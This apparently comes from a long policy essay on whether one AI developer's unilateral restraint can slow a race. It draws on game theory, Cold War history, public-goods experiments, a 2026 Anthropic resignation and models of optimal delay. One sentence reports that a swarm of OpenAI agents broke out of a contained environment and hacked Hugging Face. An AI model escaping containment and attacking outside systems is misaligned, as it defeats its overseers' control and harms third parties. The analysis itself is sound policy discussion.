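### How expecting a race can cause one

In a stag hunt, expecting the other side to race can cause a race. Suppose both sides put the chance of catastrophe at 15%, so each will pause only if it is at least 63% confident that the other will too. If each is only 60% confident, both race, even though both would rather pause together. Each then sees the other racing and concludes that its doubts were justified. Had each been 65% confident, both would have paused, and their confidence would have seemed justified too.

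The two sides' aims and the technology are the same in all of these outcomes, so Carlsmith thinks it matters a great deal whether people assume their opponents will defect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise call the view that nations should race a potential self-fulfilling prophecy, because a country that races may convince its rivals they must race to avoid domination.

In a true prisoner's dilemma, more trust would not help, since each side would race even if it were sure that the other would not. A self-fulfilling race is hard to recognise from inside. Everyone in it can point to rivals who are racing and have no plans to stop, so premise 1 seems to be confirmed daily, but they can't observe how those rivals would have behaved if they had expected others to hold back.

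Better information about rivals does not reliably make a race safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on the risk of disaster. Roussel and colleagues found that states are most tempted to cut corners when they are closely matched, so a country that learns its lead is smaller than it thought may become more dangerous.

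### Races that were not there

People have been sure they were in a race when they were not. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe two American examples in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

Many scientists pressed for an American atomic bomb, or worked on it, because they feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. In June 1942, however, Hitler decided against a full-scale effort. His armaments chief and his physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Americans didn't know this, and by 1944 they were spending 0.4% of their national output on a race in which they were the only serious competitor. Belfield and Ruhl still think the scientists were right to go ahead, given what they knew in 1942.

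The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in *Rotblat Account* that, towards the end of 1944, it became evident the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He had joined only because of the German threat, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Many colleagues had given the same reason for joining, but they stayed. The most common explanation he heard was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. The security officers had made him promise not to discuss his reason for leaving, so his colleagues could not learn from his departure that anyone thought the work had lost its purpose.

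The second case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental missiles and might soon be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. They called for a crash missile programme, and the government began one. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, later revealed that a secret 1961 estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, against about 40 American ones. The Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but their views didn't prevail. According to Belfield and Ruhl, the programme's main effect was to hasten a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

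Belfield and Ruhl chose these cases because the fears were wrong, and they acknowledge that not every such sprint is a mistake. American intelligence has also underestimated a rival, expecting the Soviets to need about a decade to build the atomic bomb they tested in 1949. Their two cases show that able people with access to secret intelligence can be confident and wrong about a race, though not how often this happens. AI may make such errors easier. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily and so provoke others into chasing abilities that nobody has. The risk is smaller among companies that sell their models to the public, since rivals can test those models.

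The same two cases support premise 1 when seen from the German and Soviet sides. The Americans built the atomic bomb even though Germany had held back, and built dozens of missiles even though the Soviets had built only four. This restraint didn't stop the Americans at first because they didn't know about it. Most of the scientists at Los Alamos carried on even after they learned that Germany had held back. Even public restraint can fail to stop a rival. When the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

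## Whether one party's restraint changes what rivals do

Rivals can react to a public halt, unlike the secret restraint of Germany and the Soviet Union. If they slow down in response, premise 1 of the futility argument is false.

Three researchers then at OpenAI made an early attempt to say when companies would hold back. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, assumed that a company compares its average payoff from restraint with its average payoff from racing, given how likely it thinks its rival is to restrain itself. They named five factors that favour restraint. One is trust, meaning confidence that the rival will hold back. The other four concern payoffs and lower the amount of trust a company needs. Here is what a modest change in each payoff would do in the stag hunt described earlier:

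| Factor | Change in payoff | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original stag hunt | 50% |
| Shared upside | Joint restraint is worth 4, not 3 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Restraining alone is worth 0.5, not 0 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Racing against a restrained rival is worth 1, not 2 | 33% |
| Shared downside | A joint race is worth 0.5, not 1 | 33% |

These figures are for two sides that choose at the same time. If one side goes first, its best choice depends on how likely the rival is to restrain itself after seeing restraint and after seeing a race. Suppose A goes first and B would certainly race if A did. Racing then gives A 1, while restraint gives A 3 if B follows and 0 if B doesn't, so restraint has the higher expected payoff when B's chance of following is above one in three. The threshold is the same in the prisoner's dilemma, where those three payoffs are identical, but A has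 less reason to expect B to follow because B could get 4 by racing instead.

### How restraint can move a rival

A rival that races only because it fears being left behind can stop once it sees that the other side has stopped. Askell and colleagues argue that this reassurance builds on itself, because a company that visibly trusts its rival more gives the rival a reason to trust it in return. Distrust builds in the same way, so they see value in some forgiveness, which keeps one misunderstanding from setting this off. Reassurance gives a rival no reason to stop if it sees no danger and expects to win.

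A rival that would otherwise race might still change its mind about the danger if the leading company halted its training. A halt is more convincing than a warning, which a company might issue just to win sympathy or to saddle its competitors with regulation. Few companies would give up a year's lead unless they believed the danger was real. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the leading company has found evidence of a serious danger. If companies with such evidence issue warnings 90% of the time and companies without it 60% of the time, a warning should raise the rival's estimate only to 39%. If companies with the evidence halt their training 50% of the time and the others 5%, a halt should raise it to 81%. A halt would be less convincing from a company that was short of money or chips and had to slow down anyway.

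Staff and the public can also pressure a rival. Engineers can ask why their employer is still training bigger models when a competitor has stopped, and can move to the competitor if they dislike the answer. To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues mostly treated companies as if they cared only about profit. They didn't believe this, and warned that treating companies this way could help make it true.

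One party's restraint can become a norm that others adopt. It helps if the rule is simple enough that anyone can tell who is keeping it, but some norms also need enforcement. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of self-regulation, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

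### How it can fail or backfire

When a leader stops, the companies behind it may relax because they have less to catch up with, or speed up because first place is within reach. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that was far behind nearly quadrupled its chance of winning by racing while the leader paused.

A company that stops improving its models will also lose customers to rivals that keep improving theirs, and those customers' money will pay for the rivals' chips and staff. Investors may react even sooner. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell in September 2026 after the companies' leaders merely called for a slowdown.

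A rival may read restraint as a sign that a company has run out of ideas or a country has become timid, and speed up its own work. Or it may assume that the work continues in secret. In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor argued that a halt by a single company or country is not credible without assurances. The contributor expected such a halt to do little about the wider race and to help the least responsible developers.

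### Leading by example in the laboratory

To study whether people follow a good example, economists have them play a public goods game. *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2007) reports a version in which groups of four played 16 rounds, and each player received 25 tokens a round. Players could keep their tokens or put them in a common pot, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Each player finished the round with 40 tokens if everyone contributed everything, compared with 25 if nobody contributed. But the game is a four-player prisoner's dilemma, because a player who put in 25 tokens got only 10 of them back, so each player earned most by keeping everything, whatever the others did.

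In the ordinary game, everyone chooses at once, but in the leadership version one player contributes first and the others see the amount before they choose. Contributions were higher with a leader, especially when the leader could exclude members from the group. Leadership would have made no difference if all the players were selfish and expected the others to be selfish too, because followers would still do best by keeping their tokens and the leader would know it.

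Later experiments have mostly had similar results. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled the individual decisions from 14 experiments with randomly chosen leaders. On average, players contributed 38% of their tokens in groups without a leader and 51% in groups with one. Eleven of the experiments included both kinds of group, and in those a leader raised contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points.

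Followers give less than their leaders, who contributed 60% of their tokens compared with the followers' 48%. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, similarly found that followers give about 79% of what the leader gives. In the pooled data, when a leader gave 10 percentage points more, followers gave about 7 points more. This may be partly because leaders give more when they expect followers to do the same. To the extent that followers do copy leaders, they copy low contributions as well as high ones, which suggests that a front-runner who races also sets an example.

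With the average contributions above, a leader in the four-player game would finish a round with about 30.4 tokens and each follower with 33.4. Without a leader, everyone would finish with about 30.7. The leader therefore loses only about 0.3 tokens by leading, while each follower gains about 2.7. Eichenseer also found that leaders earn less than followers but are usually no worse off than the average player in a leaderless group. Even so, few people want to lead. When Güth and colleagues let groups decide whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to install one, although groups with leaders did much better.

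A model by Eisenkopf and Kölpin may explain why a leader's example works in some groups and not in others. It divides players into free riders, who never contribute, and conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect enough others to do so. The leader's choice matters only when free riders are neither rare nor too common. If they are rare, the cooperators contribute even after a leader has kept everything, and if they are too common, nobody contributes, whatever the leader does. In the four-player game, a leader who cared only about money would gain by contributing everything if she expected more than half of her followers to match her.

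Some experiments showed no clear benefit from leadership. Gürerk and colleagues (2018) found that rewards and punishments raised contributions more than a good example did, and that adding a good example to them brought no further improvement.

These experiments are good evidence that many people respond to an example even when ignoring it would earn them more, but much weaker evidence about companies and governments in a race. Players could see exactly what the leader had given, and a leader whom nobody followed could give less in the next round. A free rider earned a few extra tokens but could not use them to dominate the group permanently. One of the 14 experiments, by Moxnes and van der Heijden, came closer to a race because players had to hold back from an investment that harmed the whole group, and leaders helped there too.

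### Three examples set by governments

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, without asking for anything in return. This was a fairly small sacrifice, because American officials doubted that the weapons would be reliable in war and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that poorer countries would copy the American programme and acquire an inexpensive weapon of mass destruction.

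Other governments' public response to Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was better than he could reasonably have expected. The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it agreed to one on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, and most countries have joined it.

The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Soon after signing the convention banning such weapons, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Russian government admitted to the programme only in 1992.

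The convention had no inspections, so Moscow could not check that the Americans had stopped. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has reported that American intelligence also used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of a continuing American programme. If so, one part of the government was undermining the reassurance another part had offered. The case shows that a rival can sign up to a norm and break it on a huge scale. But the Soviet programme was decades old in 1969 and might have grown just as much if the Americans had kept theirs, so the case isn't good evidence that Nixon's restraint backfired.

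Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and offered to continue the moratorium if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused. It pointed out that the Soviets had just finished a round of tests, said it needed tests to keep American weapons reliable and modern, and doubted that anyone could verify a ban. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, while the Americans carried out more than twenty tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after the first American test of that year.

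The Soviet moratorium failed to get the Americans to stop testing, but it did have effects inside the United States. In 1986, the Soviet authorities let a private group of American scientists install seismic instruments near their main test site in Kazakhstan, which weakened the argument that a test ban could not be verified. That summer, the House of Representatives voted to block money for most nuclear tests for a year, though it dropped the measure before it became law. Negotiations on testing began in late 1987. When Gorbachev announced another moratorium in 1991, Congress imposed an American one within a year. By then the Cold War had ended, so the earlier moratorium probably deserves only a little of the credit.

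In the most successful of the three examples, countries had to give up the least. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. The following April, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind and invited other countries to do the same. Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea followed within months. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all countries to make the same pledge. By the end of 2023, 37 countries had made it, including the United States.

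Most of the countries that joined the American pledge not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles had no such missiles, so they gave up very little. Only three countries besides the United States had destroyed satellites with missiles: Russia, China and India. None of them had made the pledge by the end of 2023, and Russia and China voted against the UN resolution calling for it. No country carried out a destructive test in the three years after the American announcement, but such tests were already rare, with only four between 2007 and 2021. If tests came at random at that rate, a three-year period would pass without one nearly half the time. The pledge created a norm that a rival would now have to defy openly, but it is less clear that it has changed what any rival does.

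### A resignation at Anthropic

An individual's restraint hardly affects the speed of a race directly, so almost all of its influence must come from how others respond. Rotblat left Los Alamos under orders not to explain himself. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven social media posts. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people had seen the posts within two days.

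Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google's AI work and xAI had agreed that development should slow down.

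A TechRadar article also called *Pacing the Frontier* describes the executives' calls as following the resignation, but Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations gives several other causes. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had reported that users were trying to get its models' help with research that could lead to biological weapons. More scientists were issuing warnings, and more people were seeing for themselves what AI could do.

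Amodei's views were not new either. He had signed the employees' letter in July, and in June Anthropic had said it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did. Coxon reached an enormous audience and drew public agreement from senior people at the company he had left. He probably also influenced when the executives spoke and how many people listened. Nothing suggests that he convinced the executives of the danger, and they might have called for a slowdown that autumn without him.

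Calling for a slowdown is also different from slowing down. Anthropic did commit on its own to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. It later undertook to try a 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research, and a six-week delay to a pretraining run. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a rapid takeoff, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The delay to the training run would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. (Whether executives who take such small steps mean what they say is a separate dispute.)

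Neither government changed course. President Trump said the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted "to keep it that way". The Chinese government dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had warned in his essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, which was unlikely to reassure China.

Mowshowitz, who defends unilateral stopping against Alexander's criticisms of SURA, thinks people who quit the big laboratories and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. Coxon's departure supports this as far as public attention goes, but it was exceptional. By paddo's count, Coxon's posts received 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, so the next researcher to quit should not expect the same response.

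### Restraint with a way out

An agent can limit its losses by restraining itself first and stopping if nobody follows. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a version of this for the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a series of small steps in advance, explains that they are meant to reduce tension, and invites the other side to respond in whatever way it likes. It carries out the steps on schedule even if there is no response at first. Each step must be easy to check and too small to endanger the country taking it, which keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout. If the other side responds in kind, the steps get bigger. If the other side tries to take advantage, the first side resists, but only enough to restore the earlier position.

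In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet press printed his speech, and in August the two countries signed a treaty with Britain banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later described these months as an experiment with a strategy like Osgood's. But the treaty may also have had other causes, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, they had been discussing a test ban for years, and both had recently completed large series of tests. Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium was less like Osgood's plan because it was one large step that he kept extending, and he had little more to offer when the Americans did not respond.

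A party that can abandon its restraint may need much less confidence that its rival will follow. Suppose A and B play the stag hunt for 12 months and B will race if A does. Racing all year gives A 12 points. Restraint all year gives A 36 points if B follows at once and 0 if B never does, so it beats racing on average only if B's chance of following is above 33%. If A instead gives up after one month without a response, it still gets 11 points when B doesn't follow, so a chance above 4% is enough. This option lowers what Askell and colleagues call A's exposure. The calculation assumes that losing a month does no lasting damage, which may be wrong in a close race in which AI is speeding up AI research.

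Irving's company pause has this form. It would cover large training runs and perhaps smaller experiments aimed at making models more capable. The company would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition that suits everyone, and adapt the definition as others joined. Its staff would work on safety and products in the meantime, so the company would still have people and income if it had to resume.

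Alexander had argued that a company would be easier to persuade if it only had to promise to pause when others did. Irving replied that companies rarely act on evidence as ambiguous as the evidence about their rivals. OpenAI's 2018 charter illustrates the difficulty. According to Askell and colleagues, OpenAI committed itself to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shared its values and was close to building AGI first. OpenAI would have to decide whether a competitor met these conditions, and it would have a strong interest in deciding that none did.

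Irving's own plan has this problem too, because someone has to judge whether rivals have followed before training resumes. A rival might announce a pause and keep running experiments, or slow down for a few months because it was short of chips. But while the evidence is unclear, a company that has promised to pause after others do will keep racing, whereas one that has already paused will stay paused until it decides otherwise. The paused company could make that decision easier by announcing at the start when it will review the pause and what rivals would have to do to count as following.

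The AI Futures Project wants the United States to take a similar step by pausing development. Lifland and colleagues think an international agreement is probably unavoidable because the American lead is too short for the slowdown they consider necessary. The pause would buy time and "signal seriousness to China" during the negotiations. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development only as fast as it needed to avoid losing, while also trying to slow China down.

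A national pause would be a far stronger signal than an executive's essay, because it would require a real sacrifice and bind every American company at once. Chinese officials would find it hard to dismiss the pause as a way to protect the American lead while the United States was giving up that lead. But the pause would reassure them only if they could verify it, which the Soviets could not do after 1969. They might also notice that the fallback plan includes efforts to hold China back, and suspect that Washington was preparing for the talks to fail. The United States would be similarly unsure of China's intentions, and would have to decide when slow negotiations and continued Chinese research showed that China was determined to race.

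## When restraint only delays the race

Suppose a leading AI company stops, nobody follows, and a rival builds the same dangerous system a few months later. The race ends the same way, but to show that stopping achieved nothing, a defender of the futility argument also needs premise 3, that restraint brings no other good, including useful delay. A delay might only postpone the harm, give people time to make it less likely, or make matters worse.

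### The same catastrophe, three months later

If AI were certain to kill all 8 billion people alive, and one company's exit delayed this by three months, the exit would add 2 billion person-years of life. Fifty million people who each died 40 years early would lose the same amount.

The company has only postponed deaths, but so does every doctor who saves a life. A surgeon who gives a patient ten more years hasn't failed just because the patient will eventually die. Three months is much less, but health services pay for cancer drugs that extend patients' lives by about that much. Restraint that only postpones a catastrophe is therefore not strictly futile, and the US Supreme Court has accepted similar reasoning about slowing greenhouse gas emissions.

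Postponement matters much less to someone who thinks the worst thing about extinction is the loss of all future generations, because three months hardly changes that loss. They will care mainly about whether the delay makes extinction less likely.

### Time to make it less likely

Now suppose the catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening, and each month of safety work lowers this by half a percentage point. A three-month delay lowers the chance by 1.5 points, which saves 120 million lives on average. If each of those people would otherwise have had 40 years left, that is 4.8 billion person-years. Postponing the catastrophe by three months without making it less likely would save only 400 million person-years.

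The half point is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure. It also leaves out the people advanced AI might have saved during those three months.

### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than any scientist might find cures for much of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

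Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, people get (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

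His next model lets the launch wait while safety work reduces the risk. Let p be the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which it shrinks. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ (1 in 40) before the launch and m₁ (1 in 1,400) after a successful one. The delay that gives people now alive the longest lives on average is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

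| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work reduces it fairly slowly. If the work goes very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly advances, waiting achieves little. The best delay also depends on other assumptions. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, it is 8.1 months. It rises to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, but falls to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good.

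Under the formula, a short delay is worthwhile if the risk is falling each year by more than (1 − p)m₀ − m₁, which is 1.9 percentage points when the risk is 20%. In the example above, the risk falls by half a point a month, or 6 points a year, well above that threshold. If the risk kept shrinking at that proportional rate, the best delay would be a little over three years. On these numbers, Bostrom's paper supports far more delay than one company could bring about by stopping, though readers may take it as a case against pausing.

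The required reduction in risk is probably smaller still, because Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. A constant rate of 2.5% gives people 40 more years on average, but most people die in old age, so fewer die in the next few months than that rate implies. At the lower rate, a delay is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than about half a percentage point a year.

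We can make the same comparison in lives. About 15 million people would die of other causes during a three-month delay. If superintelligence had an 80% chance of going well, and would have saved all of them if it did, the delay would lose about 12 million lives on average and save 120 million.

But if the risk didn't fall at all during those three months, the delay would gain only 400 million person-years by postponing the catastrophe, while the 12 million would lose about 17 billion, or some 1,400 years each. On Bostrom's assumptions about the benefits, mere postponement is worthwhile only if the catastrophe is at least 90% likely. Postponement is therefore a good reason for restraint to give someone who says that doom is certain, but a poor one to give someone who thinks AI will probably turn out well.

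Some critics reject this way of counting. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on superintelligence. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they object that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure. Bostrom's models cover only the interests of people alive today. He left future generations for later work, and he doesn't claim that the models settle what anyone should do.

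Carlsmith calls ignoring future people "a morally glaring omission". For humanity as a whole, the main drawback of waiting is that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster might end civilisation first. Carlsmith puts that chance at roughly 0.1% a year, so a delay would be worthwhile if each year of it cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. But taking future generations into account doesn't always make waiting the better choice. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also weighs AI against other threats to humanity, and Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

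### How much delay one exit buys

Suppose company A would build the first dangerous system in January, company B in April and company C in June. If only A stops, the system arrives in April, three months later. If only B or only C stops, A still builds it in January and there is no delay. The direct delay from a leader's exit is therefore roughly its lead over the next company, while a follower's exit usually causes no direct delay. If A and B both stop, the system arrives in June, so B's exit adds two months to the delay from A's.

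B's date may also move. B might finish in March if it hires A's researchers and buys the chips A no longer needs. But B might have been learning from A, in which case it will slow down when A does. Joachim Schaeffer and a pseudonymous co-author make this point about China in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026). Chinese models get some of their ability from American ones, especially through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Smuggled chips and espionage also contribute. Schaeffer and the co-author argue that the gap that matters for a pause is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down, which could be larger than today's.

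In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. CA23 estimated Anthropic's lead at perhaps less than a month.

Other estimates of the gap between the United States and China are similar to Amodei's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. It suggests that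 the gap might be widening because American companies now use AI to develop their next models.

A few figures make the race look closer. Epoch AI found that the best models with freely downloadable weights, which include DeepSeek's, had been only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a performance gap of just 2.7%, but a small difference in scores can still take months to make up. All these comparisons also depend on which abilities the tests cover. That summer, British and American government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was significantly weaker than the best recent models at cyberattacks.

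A complete stop by the leading American company would therefore probably delay the race by a few weeks to a few months. A stop by the whole United States might delay it by half a year or more.

Stopping only part of the work causes a much shorter delay. Lifland and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay sets progress back by only two or three days, because its other research continues and better methods can make up for most of a late start. By contrast, they estimate that a rule making every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months.

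Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Anyone who agrees should accept that the longer delay from a leader's complete exit would also have some value. They could still argue that the exit would do more harm than good, for example by passing the lead to a less careful company.

### Who uses the time, and for what

When A stops, B's safety team doesn't gain any time, because B was always going to finish in April. Any reduction in risk has to come from other people, such as academics, A's engineers if they move to safety research, and governments that use the three months to pass laws or negotiate. B must then adopt what they produce. If B ignores A's research, its system will be as dangerous in April as if A had carried on.

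The uses of a delay also depend on its length. Carlsmith hopes AI systems will do most AI safety research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. That work could make some progress within months. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use a pause to make people more intelligent, so that smarter researchers could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade, so one company's exit would do little to help it.

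The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a company builds a system capable of AGI but before it releases it, because researchers can then study the actual system instead of guessing about it, and use it to help them. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about another year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. A three-month pause at that stage would therefore produce much more safety progress than one today, provided the company still has a lead by then.

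AI that speeds up AI research could make those months more valuable still. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind when progress is steady. But if progress suddenly accelerates, the first company to reach that point could get many years' worth of progress ahead. A rival that reached the same point three months later would give the world only three calendar months, but if AI systems were also doing safety research, they might do years' worth of it in that time.

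### How a delay could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most of them concern governments, which might write useless rules, move the research into the military or build intrusive surveillance to enforce a ban. He thinks a front-runner that uses up its lead by slowing down is less likely to cause many of these problems. Three of his worries bear directly on whether delay is worthwhile.

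One risk of a pause is overhang, the build-up of chips and ideas while training has stopped. When training resumes, developers could use all of it at once, and the next model might be far more capable than the last. Society would have had no chance to get used to the models in between.

This problem grows with the length of the pause. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that, every eight months, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance. At that rate, three months of research would make the same chips about 30% more productive, and two years would make them eight times as productive. These gains could come faster now that AI does some of the research.

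Catching up after a pause can use up some or all of the time gained. If the whole field paused for a year and then made up half the lost ground in one jump, the net delay would be six months. The pause wouldn't normally bring the catastrophe forward, because developers would be catching up to where they would have been without it. The main danger is the jump, which could be riskier than steady progress. A single company's exit creates little of this danger, since its rivals keep releasing intermediate models. For a national or global pause, Carlsmith prefers restraint at each new level of capability to one long halt followed by an unrestricted race.

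Bostrom also worries that a pause could come too early. If nothing bad happens, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would do more good. Suppose a month's pause today would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, while a month at the critical stage would cut it by 1 point. Pausing today is then a mistake if it makes the later pause more than 10 percentage points less likely. A company that uses up its three-month lead now won't have it later, but a pause may not use up political willingness in the same way. Lifland and colleagues value Anthropic's planned 14-day wait partly as practice, and institutions that have paused once may find it easier the next time. There is little evidence either way, since no country has yet paused AI development.

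The remaining fear is that a pause might never end. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always finds a reason to wait a little longer. They might put off the launch each time the date arrived, and a temporary ban would become permanent without anyone deciding it should.

On Bostrom's assumptions, three months of safety work that cut the risk from 20% to 18.5% would add about 19 years to each person's life expectancy. A permanent halt would reduce it by about 1,100 years, so even a 2% chance of one would cancel the gain. People who doubt that superintelligence would let them live for 1,400 years, or who think it is much more dangerous, will accept a larger chance of a permanent halt.

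This is a reason for caution about a worldwide ban with strong enforcement. It hardly counts against one company stopping, because that delays the technology only until the next company catches up. Bostrom himself thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and that the danger is greater when one dominant country or an international body controls the timing. Defenders of the futility argument can't use this objection, since their argument assumes that rivals will go ahead.

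### When a delay is long enough to matter

Delay defeats the futility argument if

fall in risk × number of people > chance that AI goes well × deaths while waiting + lives lost through side effects.

With a three-month delay and the numbers above, the left side is 120 million lives, and deaths during the wait come to about 12 million. Side effects, including overhang and a less careful company taking the lead, would have to raise the risk by about 1.3 percentage points to cancel the benefit. If they raised it by less, premise 3 would be false, and the company would have to weigh the lives saved against its own sacrifice.

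The sacrifice of leaving the race would have to be enormous to excuse staying in it. If leaving destroyed a company worth a trillion dollars, the cost would be about $9,000 for each life saved. American government agencies typically approve safety rules that cost several million dollars per life saved.

A delay of only a few days is a weak basis for saying that a company has a duty to give up its business. On the same assumptions, with risk falling by half a point for each month of delay, even two or three days would save about 3 million lives. But that figure comes from a fall in risk of only 0.04 points, and risk could rise by more than that if whoever takes the lead is slightly less careful. Nobody can estimate these effects precisely enough to know whether the delay would reduce risk overall. The case is stronger for a company that has a lead of several months, has nearly finished a dangerous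 system and has safety work ready to do.

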